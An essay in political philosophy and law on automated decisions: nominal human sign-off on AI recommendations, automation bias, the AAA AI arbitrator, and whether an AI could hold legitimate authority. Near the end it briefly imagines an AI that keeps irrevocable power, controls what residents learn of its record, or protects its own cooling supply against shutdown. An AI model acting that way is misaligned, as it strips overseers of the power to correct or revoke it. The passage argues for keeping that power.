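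There is now evidence that this happens. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4 million applications to 156 employers that all bought their screening from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or didn't. Of those who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendations, more than chance would produce. The models differed, and at least one of them would have recommended each applicant. But people would have needed to send 25 applications to bring the risk of total rejection below one in 1,000, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment, in which researchers had sent 83,000 applications to 108 large firms, and found the pattern that independent decisions would produce.

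Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that a shared algorithm doesn't leave more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten will be jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm, because once the top candidate takes a job, the next firm hires the runner-up. They concede that the outcome can differ if everyone above a fixed score is hired, though they think this is an odd way to imagine a job market. But disability benefit does work this way. The state has no set number of places, so nobody gains one when the program refuses Ines.

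Hedden and Raghavan report that Creel has since put the argument in Scanlon's terms, holding that people whom a shared algorithm excludes everywhere can reasonably reject it if an alternative that imposes little burden would reduce such exclusion and not merely move it to someone else. Creel's preferred alternative is for firms to add some randomness to their decisions, which doesn't require a human. A second program with different weaknesses would also help Ines, and it could answer her in a day. Human officials who share a prejudice, or who all follow the same bad guidance, can shut a person out just as completely as a shared algorithm can. Ines has a claim to a different decider, but so far the only reason for that decider to be human is convenience.

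### Which principles survive

A right of appeal can therefore be justified without assuming that a human decision-maker has special value. The only people who could object to it are those who pay for it or wait a little longer because of it, and their burdens are smaller than that of Ines, who stands to lose five years of income.

An opt-out can still be justified on other grounds. Scanlon thinks people have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own choices, even though some will choose badly. A claimant who insists on the panel accepts a nine-month wait and a one-in-ten risk of a wrongful refusal. If the agency has told her this plainly, she can't complain that it let her choose, much as the resident who climbed the barrier can't blame the city. The opt-out becomes harder to defend if so many people use it that those who appeal have to wait years for the panel.

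A ban is much harder to justify, because it also binds people who would rather have the machine decide. In the imagined city's bail courts, a harmless defendant has a one-in-five chance of being jailed needlessly if the program decides and a one-in-four chance if a human judge does. To refuse her request for the program, the city needs a non-instrumental reason strong enough to outweigh that difference, and it must also explain why she can't waive the human decision in her own case. The duty to bear a decision's moral weight, which Susienka defends, would be a reason of this sort.

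If people's complaints are compared after the outcomes are known, even a weak reason of this kind could be decisive. Suppose a judge jails one harmless defendant and the program jails another for just as long. The second can also complain that nobody took responsibility for deciding to jail her, so her complaint is slightly stronger. Because the test doesn't add up different people's complaints, it makes no difference that the judges jail 400 more people, which is hard to believe. The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a similar problem with a choice between one person suffering agony for 100 years and a million people each suffering it for one day less. Contractualists can reply that complaints this close count as equal, and that numbers may then break the tie. If so, a ban on bail programs is justified only if being judged by a machine is a serious wrong even compared with months in jail.

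The ban is easier to defend where a program isn't more accurate, or where nobody can tell whether it is, as with a court's judgement of how strongly to condemn a crime. Nobody can then show that the ban denies anyone a better decision, so even a modest non-instrumental complaint may be the strongest one left. If complaints of that kind don't count at all, nothing supports a ban even in these cases, and Ines's appeal could go to another machine.

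## Whether a human signature on an AI recommendation is enough

Public bodies often avoid choosing between an official and a program by using both. A program reads Omar's disability claim and recommends stopping his benefit, Ruth clicks "approve", and the letter goes out in her name. Officially, a human has decided. But if Ruth has to clear 120 recommendations in an eight-hour day, she has four minutes for each, and Omar's medical records run to 60 pages.

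Nominal sign-off is human approval of an AI recommendation by someone with little real power, time or knowledge to depart from it. In a real review, the person signing reads the file, knows what kinds of mistakes the AI makes, and is free to decide differently. Many arrangements fall between the two. Whether either is enough depends on why we wanted a human to be involved.

### What a signature adds

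If Ruth approves everything, Omar is exactly as likely to get a correct decision as he would be without her. Her signature doesn't make the reasons in his letter true, so she may unknowingly sign a false explanation like Nadia's. If she studied the file, she could give him reasons of her own. But Pasquale values writing reasons because the writing can change the decision, and a change is less likely when she starts from a finished draft.

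A judge who signs every sentence an AI recommends, like Isaac Taylor's Judge Joe, can't use the length of a sentence to express how serious the crime was, but a judge who really reviewed the recommendation could.

Equality is a harder case because real review has a drawback here. If Ruth can overrule the program, Omar has someone he can persuade, but he also has the same reason to flatter her that Dana had to flatter an official.

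A signature seems most useful for accountability. It identifies the official who gave the final authorization, so Omar has somebody to question, though she may not be able to answer him.

### Where the law draws the line

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an organisation might avoid it by adding a person at the end of the process. Jotwell gives the example of an algorithm that estimates how much a customer would be willing to pay for insurance. If an employee then sets the customer's price, Article 22 seems not to apply, however closely the employee follows the estimate.

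The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor score. When she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, it gave her only general information and said that its customers made the decisions. The bank couldn't have explained the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had produced it. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract.

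On this reasoning, whether a decision is automated depends on how much the recommendation determines the result, not just on whether a person is present at the end of the process. If Ruth follows the program in nearly every case, Omar can argue that the program's recommendation was the decision. But the ruling doesn't define how much reliance is too much, and a high rate of agreement could also mean that the program is usually right.

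Britain has since put a test of this kind into law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, explains that a reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. She must do this for every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. Designing the system doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

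But the same act made it easier to make decisions without a human. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the act replaced a general prohibition with a more permissive system based on safeguards, which took effect in February 2026. An agency that admits its decisions are automated can now often go ahead, provided that people can contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as Omar's medical records. The best feature of the change may be that, for other decisions, the agency has less reason to pretend that a person reviewed them.

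The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a revision that would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights network EDRi (2026). EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text from the member states appeared to drop this change. The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and still have to settle a final text with the European Parliament.

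### What reviewers do

All these rules assume that a person with enough authority and training can supervise an algorithm. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined this assumption in 41 policy documents that give official mandates or guidance on human oversight. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and some demand "meaningful" human input. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies call for, and that the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms without fixing them.

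One difficulty is that people defer to a machine even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. These radiologists were specialists looking directly at the evidence, whereas Ruth has only a summary and four minutes to review it.

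People also override machines when they shouldn't. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. It found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges were more likely to use relevant information the algorithm didn't have, and less likely to overreact to striking events.

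Human reviewers can catch some of a system's serious errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child welfare hotline use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. The staff had talked to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they could check the score against other information.

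Michigan's MiDAS system flagged unemployment claims as fraudulent, sometimes with human involvement and sometimes without. According to Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, about 85% of the 40,195 claims it flagged by algorithm alone between 2013 and 2015 were not fraudulent. When people worked with the system, about 44% of the accusations were false. Human involvement apparently prevented many false accusations, but an agency still needs a different system when so many of its accusations are wrong.

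Language models add a new problem because they can give the reviewer an argument as well as a score. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), 50 doctors worked through difficult cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

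*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a later trial that tested how wrong advice from a model affected 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who saw only correct advice scored about 85%, while those who saw advice with errors planted in half the cases averaged about 73%. Training reviewers is sensible, but this training didn't protect the doctors from plausible mistakes.

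Unlike most medical cases, many benefit claims have no known answer. This makes Ruth's position worse, because she may never learn which of her approvals were mistakes.

### The reviewer's dilemma

The better a system becomes, the less a reviewer can usefully correct. Suppose that Ruth really does review each recommendation. She catches half of the program's mistakes, but she also wrongly overturns 5% of its correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 claims, the results depend on how good the program is:

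| Program's mistakes | Mistakes Ruth corrects | Mistakes Ruth adds | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 100 | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

Ruth is equally skilled in every row, but her review prevents 60 mistakes with the worst program and nearly triples the number of mistakes with the best. If the program's error rate is *e*, and she catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct results, review improves accuracy only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*. With these figures, review helps only if the program errs in more than about 9% of cases.

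If Ruth cares only about accuracy, she should therefore sign the best program's recommendations without reading them. She may gradually start doing this anyway, because someone who finds 20 errors in 1,000 files will learn that agreeing is nearly always safe. The agency then has nominal sign-off, though nobody intended it.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Combining them helped where people alone were better than the AI, and hurt where the AI alone was better.

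Careful review also uses up the time that automation was supposed to save. Clyde (2021) argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* that if an agency had the staff to review decisions thoroughly enough to justify them as their own, it wouldn't need the automation. This is mostly right, but checking is sometimes much quicker than deciding. Ruth can confirm in a minute that a medical report the program cites is in the file, but checking that the program gave it the right weight takes longer.

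The dilemma is weaker if the reviewer has information that the program lacks, as the hotline staff and the best bail judges did. Ruth would probably add more by phoning Omar for ten minutes than by rereading what the program has already processed. She can't phone everyone, so the agency might have her concentrate on claims where the program's recommendation is uncertain or the person has contested a fact. But the British guidance treats the remaining claims as solely automated, so the best use of her attention leaves some claims without a human decision-maker.

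### What the human is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) argue in *Humans in the Loop* that lawmakers often add a person to an automated process without saying why. They list nine possible roles for that person, including correcting errors, giving reasons, protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility, slowing the process down and preserving somebody's job (the "warm body" role). An arrangement that suits one role may be useless for another. If Ruth is there to slow things down, she can't do that with a target of 120 claims a day, and she ought to meet Omar if her role is to treat him with respect. *Humans in the Loop* also warns that a human and a machine working together can have the weaknesses of both, so the combination needs its own rules.

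*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) distinguishes whether a human is involved in a decision from whether one appears to be. When the appearance is misleading, people can't respond sensibly to the decision. Omar might not appeal, for example, because he assumes that Ruth has already weighed his doctor's letter. Voters also can't decide how much automation they want while signatures conceal how much they have. A letter saying that a program had decided the claim would at least avoid this harm.

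*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adams-Prassl, 2026) examines the purposes of the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". Adams-Prassl would replace a general right to a human in the loop with human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". In Omar's case, people could decide beforehand whether to use the program and what it should count, hear his objection afterwards, and monitor the system as a whole.

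The evidence on reviewers supports much of this proposal, especially on accuracy. It is less decisive about dignity, because people can be owed a right even when it is badly enforced. If Susienka is right that someone must consider Omar in particular before a grave decision takes effect, a hearing afterwards comes too late, but Ruth's four minutes don't give him what he is owed either. The proposal would take something valuable from people who now get a real hearing, but not from those who get only nominal sign-off.

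### Whether signing fixes responsibility

Even a light sign-off might be worth keeping because it prevents everyone from blaming the machine. If Ruth's name is on the letter, Omar knows whom to ask, her superiors know whose work to examine, and she has a reason to look twice at anything odd. A person can be responsible for a decision she didn't make, just as a ship's captain answers for the ship running aground while she was asleep.

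But the captain appointed the officer on watch, gave the standing orders and could have stopped the ship. Ruth didn't choose the program or her caseload, and she may need permission to disagree. Clyde complains that reviewers like her have to accept responsibility without power. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The blame falls on Ruth, which protects the minister who adopted the program and the company that built it.

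Engin and colleagues likewise dispute that a human's formal presence is enough for accountability. If the purpose of a signature is to assign responsibility for a program that nobody can check case by case, it would be more honest for the minister to sign the decision to use the program than for Ruth to sign 120 letters a day. Ruth's signature is useful when she controls something she can answer for, such as whether the file is complete or whether Omar has had a chance to reply.

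### The AI arbitrator

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to be bound by an arbitrator's award. Since November 2025 the American Arbitration Association has offered an "AI arbitrator" for two-party construction disputes that can be settled on documents alone, if both parties opt in. According to the association's *AI Arbitrator*, the system summarises each side's claims and evidence, and the parties correct the summaries. The system then analyses the main issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises if necessary, and issues. The association reports that this is 20–25% faster than its usual process and at least 35% cheaper.

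The human arbitrator's review could be a real one. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), she may rewrite any part of the AI's draft, and the parties' corrections give her information beyond the system's analysis. But the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' feedback, and the AI selects the arbitrator. The parties never see the draft, so they can't tell whether she changed it. In response to the worry about rubber-stamping, the American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a commentary in favour of the scheme, expresses the hope that arbitrators will be "extra vigilant" because they are part of an important experiment. The experiments with radiologists and doctors give little support to that hope. Publishing how often arbitrators depart from the draft, and why, would be more persuasive.

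The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* also says that accountability "stays human". Yet under the association's rules, neither it nor the arbitrator can be held liable, and the parties agree not to call either to testify. The signature therefore carries little accountability beyond the arbitrator's name and reputation. Human arbitrators commonly have the same protection in ordinary cases, so this weakness isn't specific to the AI scheme.

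The parties' consent matters more. Under the rules they agree to let the AI make a "preliminary decision", so the arbitrator who relies on it is doing what they asked. In 2026, by contrast, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an award despite the arbitrator's signature, because the only authorities he had added to support his legal analysis didn't exist or concerned something else, and had apparently come from generative AI. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that the court objected because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide their dispute and he had given up part of that task, not because he had used AI as such.

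Arbitration Matters adds that the parties may be free to let an AI make some or all of the decision. If so, an award could bind them without a human signature, provided they consented to that. But two builders who accept an AI draft on the understanding that an experienced arbitrator will scrutinise it haven't consented to an arbitrator signing it unread. They would also struggle to prove that the arbitrator hadn't read it. The Quebec arbitrator was caught because the cases were imaginary, and Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could tell without such obvious mistakes.

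The builders can at least refuse and go to ordinary arbitration. Omar has no such alternative, so his consent can't make up for a poor review.

### Making sign-off more than nominal

Ruth needs the power to reject a recommendation without asking permission or damaging her career. If the agency makes her justify every disagreement in writing but lets her agree with one click, she has an incentive to agree because it saves time. The agency could instead require a short reason for either decision. She also needs a caseload small enough that she can read the important material, and access to the original documents and to Omar. In serious cases, she should record her own provisional view before she sees the program's recommendation, so that she has something to compare it with.

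An agency can't tell whether a reviewer is checking an AI program's recommendations from how often she overrules them. If she never does, the program may be excellent or she may have stopped reading. If she often does, she may be correcting errors or adding them. The agency could find out by mixing invented claims into her queue, some with recommendations it knows are wrong and others with recommendations it knows are right. If she approves 45 of the 50 wrong ones, her sign-off is nominal, regardless of the official procedure. If she catches 40 but also overturns many of the right ones, she is reviewing the recommendations but may be doing harm.

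Green would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before adopting a program. This is a better rule than assuming that a trained official can oversee the program and learning only from a scandal that she couldn't. Ruth should also have to defend the decision to Omar, which she can't do if she knows only what the program recommended.

If an agency can't meet these conditions, it should tell Omar that the program decided his claim. Then he would at least know that nobody has considered his side yet, and that he has good reason to ask someone to.

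## Whether an AI system could itself hold legitimate authority

An agency that lets a program decide Omar's claim can still maintain that the program is a tool and that the agency holds the authority. A bolder view is that the program itself could have the right to bind him. Joseph Raz's "service conception", the most influential theory of authority, seems to allow this. It holds that an authority is justified when it helps the people under it do what they already have reason to do.

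### Authority as a service

Leila farms beside a river that shrinks every summer. She has a duty not to pump water on days when this would leave the village downstream short. She gets this right on 70 days out of 100 when she decides alone, 85 when she follows the district's water officer, and 95 when she follows an AI system that reads every gauge on the river.

Raz's normal justification thesis is that someone has authority over you if you would probably act better on your existing reasons by accepting and following their directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. Leila's reason is the village's need for water, which existed before any instruction. The AI therefore passes the test. The officer also passes, because 85 is more than 70. But if the two disagree, Leila's reason for obeying anyone favours the AI.

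Raz adds a dependence thesis, that directives should be based on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them. The AI's instructions should therefore be based on the river and the village, not on the interests of the company that sells it. According to his pre-emption thesis, a directive also replaces those reasons in the subject's thinking instead of being added to them. The AI's instruction already accounts for the water level, so Leila would count it twice if she weighed it against the instruction. Suppose she follows the AI except on the 20 days when she feels surest that it is wrong. If it is wrong on three of those days and right on 17, she gains three good decisions and loses 17, which leaves her with 81 good decisions instead of 95.

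Raz also sets an independence condition. He thinks that people partly create their own lives through their decisions, so it is sometimes better to decide for oneself than to get the best answer (Kirby 2017, *The Service Conception*). An AI might pick better friends for Leila than she does, but she should still pick her own.

None of these conditions mentions a human. In *The Relational Conception of Practical Authority*, Adams notes the worry that Raz's theory would put us under the authority of "reliable computers", along with personal trainers and cooking instructors.

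The AI's authority would vary from person to person, though. Leila's neighbour Marcus, a retired hydrologist, gets 97 days right by himself, so the AI has no authority over him. Raz accepts that authority can vary in this way, and doubts that states have all the authority they claim. But suppose the river can supply only two farms at once. Marcus can't work out alone which of his neighbours will pump, so even he does better by following a published rota. Raz thinks this kind of coordination is a major source of political authority, and an AI could provide it if the farmers expected one another to comply.

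The dependence thesis may be harder for a machine to satisfy. Kirby reads it as requiring commands to come from the authority's own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to its subjects. Suppose the AI has learned to minimise complaints to the water company, and the villagers happen to complain whenever they run short. Its instructions might be correct on 95 days, but would go wrong once people stopped complaining. Cyr's *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* raises problems of this kind, such as spurious correlations and systems that optimise the wrong thing. Engineers could look for them by changing one input at a time, as the ministry could with Nadia's visa application. If the AI did respond to the village's needs, the dependence thesis would be no obstacle to its authority.

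### Being right and having the right to command

Himma (2007), in *Just 'Cause You're Smarter than Me Doesn't Give You a Right*, argues that good judgement alone doesn't create authority. If someone never makes a moral mistake, you ought to do whatever she says, but only because morality already requires it. Being right doesn't entitle her to punish you either. If a neighbour's child steals from you, he has wronged you, but it isn't your place to punish him. Similarly, if the AI correctly tells Leila not to pump and she pumps anyway, she has wronged the villagers, but it doesn't follow that the AI may fine her.

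Himma also compares two imaginary countries. Coercia's laws demand exactly what reason requires, but its officials think their subjects belong to an inferior race and never listen to them. Consentia's officials are no wiser than anyone else, but they consult the public, who elected them and can remove them. Coercia passes Raz's test and Consentia doesn't, even though Consentia seems to have the better claim to legitimacy. An AI that ruled only because of its success rate would have much in common with Coercia, even if it felt no contempt for anyone.

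Raz has a partial answer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the power to put people under duties from the right to rule, and thinks his test establishes only the power. On this view, the AI could give Leila a duty not to pump without being entitled to her obedience.

A case from the philosopher Thomas Christiano casts doubt on whether meeting Raz's test is enough for legitimate authority. George opposes the Nazis but agrees to run a weapons factory for them, because he would run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. Following their orders is his best way of slowing production, so by Raz's test they have authority over him. The encyclopedia suggests that authority can exist only within a minimally just system of cooperation. It also reports a view, citing Andrei Marmor (2025), that someone can have the power to impose duties despite compelling moral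 reasons against their having it. A very capable AI might also have that power despite such reasons.

Himma's argument may count against the authority of human rulers as much as that of machines. He thinks that a person who drives on the wrong side of the road does wrong by endangering people, and that the rule matters morally only because other drivers will follow it, regardless of who issued it. If so, it is hard to see how Consentia's parliament could bind anyone just by issuing a rule, and Himma doubts that consent alone can create a duty to obey.

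Another objection is that Raz's test gives authority to people who are only good advisers. In an example from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, a client would make more money by following her financial adviser than by deciding for herself, but the adviser can't demand that she obey. Raz could reply that she is free not to pursue money at all, or that people should make such decisions themselves. Adams tightens the test so that someone can have authority over you only where you already have a duty serious enough to override your right to decide for yourself. This excludes the financial adviser and an AI fitness coach, but it doesn't exclude Leila's AI, because Leila has a duty to the village.

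An AI might also be reliable without anyone being able to tell. Raz wrote in 2006 that "the legitimacy of an authority must be knowable to its subjects", since otherwise they could follow the right authority only by luck. Kirby takes this to mean that a reasonable inquiry would show them that it meets the other conditions. (Kirby argues that Raz can't consistently keep this requirement, because his account of how governments may promote good lives works only without it.)

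If the requirement stands, an AI's authority extends only as far as people can check its judgement. Leila can check yesterday's instruction against how much water reached the village, but she has no similar way to check an instruction on how to divide an inheritance fairly. An AI might have no authority on such questions even if it were much wiser than people, because they couldn't confirm that it was.

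### Standing behind a command

Strangers who tell smokers in the street to stop are giving good advice, but Adams observes that a common reply is "Just who do you think you are?" Adams argues that to command someone is to demand that she defer to you, which places her below you, makes her vulnerable to your mistakes, and makes you responsible for what she does. In Adams's view, this is justified only if she has a serious duty and is more likely to fulfil it by obeying, and if you are trustworthy and understand and accept the responsibility of commanding.

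Adams imagines that you are hiking with a doctor, far from any phone signal, when you find some badly injured people. The doctor is entitled to give you orders, and you should follow them. If you instead had only a medical program on your phone, you should still follow its instructions, because you owe the injured people your best effort. But on Adams's account, the program has no authority over you unless it understands what it is asking and accepts responsibility for the result.

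In the forest this makes little practical difference, but it matters more if an instruction is wrong and someone dies. You could ask the doctor why she told you to move him, and you could feel betrayed if she had been careless. If the program understands nothing, you have only relied on it, as Kant's neighbours may have relied on his regular walk to plan their day.

In *The Nature of Authority*, Himma defends a related condition on all authority, including wicked authority. He argues that only beings that are aware of themselves and others, and that can communicate and reason, can hold authority. These requirements don't include being human, and dogs meet some of them. But Himma derives them largely from how people use words such as "personal" and "authority". They therefore describe what we now call an authority, and that usage could change if people began to live under the instructions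 of machines.

The problem of authority doesn't depend on anyone giving orders. An engineer might propose to avoid commands by letting the AI lock Leila's pump on dry days, which would leave Leila with nothing to obey. Lazar tests this idea with "Pre-Emptopolis", an imaginary online city that needs no laws or penalties because its software makes every forbidden act impossible. We would still want to know what gave its designers the right to decide what to forbid.

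Lazar thinks language models already govern their users to some extent. Anthropic, for example, trained its Claude models partly by having a model rank possible answers against a written "constitution". In the first version, many of the principles overlapped and none took priority over the others, so the model did much of the interpreting. Lazar thinks that aligning a model with human values improves how it uses its power, but doesn't show that the model or its developers have a right to that power.

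### Membership and an equal say

Many people would rather live under their own government than under a better foreign one. Cyr (2015), in *Functional and Existential Authorities*, uses this preference to distinguish two kinds of authority. A functional authority is justified by how well it serves people. An existential authority binds people because they belong to the group it acts for. Americans accept the laws of Congress, and not those of the Canadian Parliament, without first comparing the two. A cabinet minister who loses an argument carries out the decision anyway, because refusing would call her membership in the group into question.

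Cyr's work on AI applies this distinction to government decisions. For some decisions, being right matters less than being "our decisions", or being made by a responsible moral agent. But Cyr doesn't think any issue is existential by nature, since this depends on how people regard it. The valley's residents might see the pumping rota as a technical matter but believe that only they can decide whether to abandon the village.

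Cyr describes what people take to be legitimate, so the account is mainly about acceptance. The island state that hires a foreign judge also shows that a community can act through someone who isn't a member.

Democratic theories make a stronger claim about membership. People who share a valley need common rules and will disagree about them. On Christiano's view, they treat one another as equals by giving everyone an equal say in the decision. Leila may think a new water law is unfair, but if she ignores it, she puts her own judgement above her neighbours'. This kind of authority comes from the voters' equal rights, so neither an AI nor a wise human dictator could gain it by making good decisions, however good their record.

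But this argument applies mainly to the assembly that makes the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that democratic theories of this sort treat courts and executive agencies as instruments, whose authority depends on how well they carry out the assembly's decisions and keep those decisions within the limits that equality sets. Some theorists disagree about courts. An AI therefore couldn't replace the voters or their representatives, but the argument from equal say doesn't rule out an AI replacing the water officer.

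### If people could blame an AI or wrong it

Adams's conditions would be easier to meet if an AI could answer for its mistakes. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that we have some reason to blame AI systems that can act on beliefs and goals of a basic kind, because one function of blame is to change how the wrongdoer behaves in future, and it could still do this if the wrongdoer were a machine. Blame probably couldn't serve as retribution, because retribution has to harm its target, and present systems plausibly feel no pain and have no clear interests. Altehenger and Menges also distinguish whether it makes sense to blame a system from whether the system is blameworthy.

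Suppose the AI wrongly stops Leila from pumping for a week, and she loses her crop. If her complaint makes the system more careful, blaming it has done some good. But to meet Adams's condition, the AI would also have to accept that it was responsible for what happened to her. The philosopher Christian List proposes backing AI systems with assets or insurance so that they or their legal representatives can pay compensation. This would replace the value of Leila's crop, although the money would come from whoever paid for the insurance.

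People might one day be able to wrong an AI, for instance by making it suffer. They would then have duties towards it, but this wouldn't give it a right to command them, just as our duties to babies don't give babies authority over us. Moral status could still affect who counts as a member of the community. Christiano bases the right to an equal say on equal concern for everyone's interests, so an AI with interests in how people run the valley might have a claim to a vote. That would give it the same share of authority as each of its neighbours, not a right to rule them. The residents would also have to decide how many votes to allow a system that can quickly copy itself.

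Sharing the community's fate wouldn't give the AI a right to rule either. Suppose it runs on computers that the river cools, so that a drought would shut it down. It would have a reason to protect the river, but also a reason to keep the water for itself. A water officer who owned a farm on the river would have the same conflict of interest, and we would probably ask her to let someone else decide.

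### A vote to give an AI power

Suppose the valley's 1,000 voters decide by 700 to 300 that the AI may set the rota and fine anyone who breaks it. (In Albania, by contrast, the prime minister remained responsible for the AI minister.) On the democratic view, the vote, unlike the AI's success rate, binds the 300 for the same reason that the water law binds Leila. Simmons would object that they never consented, but that objection would apply equally to a human officer's decisions.

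On Adams's account, the AI must understand and accept its responsibility, and a vote can't make it do either. The voters could reply that they have accepted the responsibility themselves, like the farmer who answers for what his dog does. In that case the authority belongs to the valley, and the AI only exercises it. Those who believe in a non-delegable core would still want humans to impose the fines.

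A narrow grant of authority is easier to justify than a broad one, because the AI's record on rivers is no evidence that it can run a school. Adams adds that the more of people's lives an authority covers, the stronger the justification it needs, because it leaves them less room to choose. People also need a way to contest the AI's decisions. Himma points out that on many accounts a regime with no way to address grievances is illegitimate, however reliable it is. A farmer who notices a broken gauge, for example, must be able to report it to someone who can correct the AI.

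The most important condition is that the voters can take the power back. If the river changes course, the AI might be right on only 60 days, fewer than the 70 on which Leila is right alone. On Raz's theory, it would then lose its authority over her unless the farmers still needed it for coordination. If the grant were irrevocable, the AI would keep its power anyway. Himma argues that authority based on consent lasts only as long as the consent does, and children born after the vote never had a say in it.

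Permanently granting power over everything would be even worse, because the voters would be using their equal say to end everyone's equal say. On the democratic theories that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, an assembly's authority rests on basic equality, so it has no authority to destroy that equality.

Human institutions can also be hard to remove, as when countries appoint judges for life. But judges eventually die, while an AI might run indefinitely, so its rule might end only if the voters ended it. If the AI had moral status, deleting it might be wrong, but the voters could take away its control of the pumps and leave it running.

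A power to revoke can also become useless while still law. Like the benefits agency, the valley would have to keep people who could take over from the AI. It would also need information that the AI didn't control, because a vote to keep the AI would mean little if the AI decided what residents read about its record. Without both, the AI could dominate the residents even though they had once voted for it.

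### Present systems and possible ones

"No AI system has legitimate authority" could be a claim about today's systems or about every system that anyone could ever build. The theories support different answers:

| What authority requires | Present systems | Possible systems |
|---|---|---|
| People do better by obeying, and can know this (Raz) | Some may qualify on narrow questions with checkable answers | More could qualify, as far as people can check them |
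| Understanding and accepting responsibility (Adams) | No good evidence that any does | A system with the right capacities could |
| Awareness of self and others, communication and reason (Himma) | Doubtful, mainly because of awareness | A system that had all of these could |
| People regard its decisions as their own (Cyr) | Unlikely on questions that people see as part of who they are | Depends on how people come to see it |
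| Everyone has an equal say in making the law (Christiano) | Could only carry out what voters decide | Could have at most an equal vote in making the law |

A language model will readily write that it accepts responsibility, but this is poor evidence that it does, just as its kind words are poor evidence that it has feelings. So there is a good case that no present system meets Adams's condition, though that case could fail if the systems' abilities change.

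According to the democratic argument, an AI system's judgement alone, however good it becomes, can't give the system the right to make law for people who never authorised it, and the same is true of even the wisest human. Showing that a human could hold an office but no possible machine could would require a further premise about what only humans can be or do, and none of these theories contains one.
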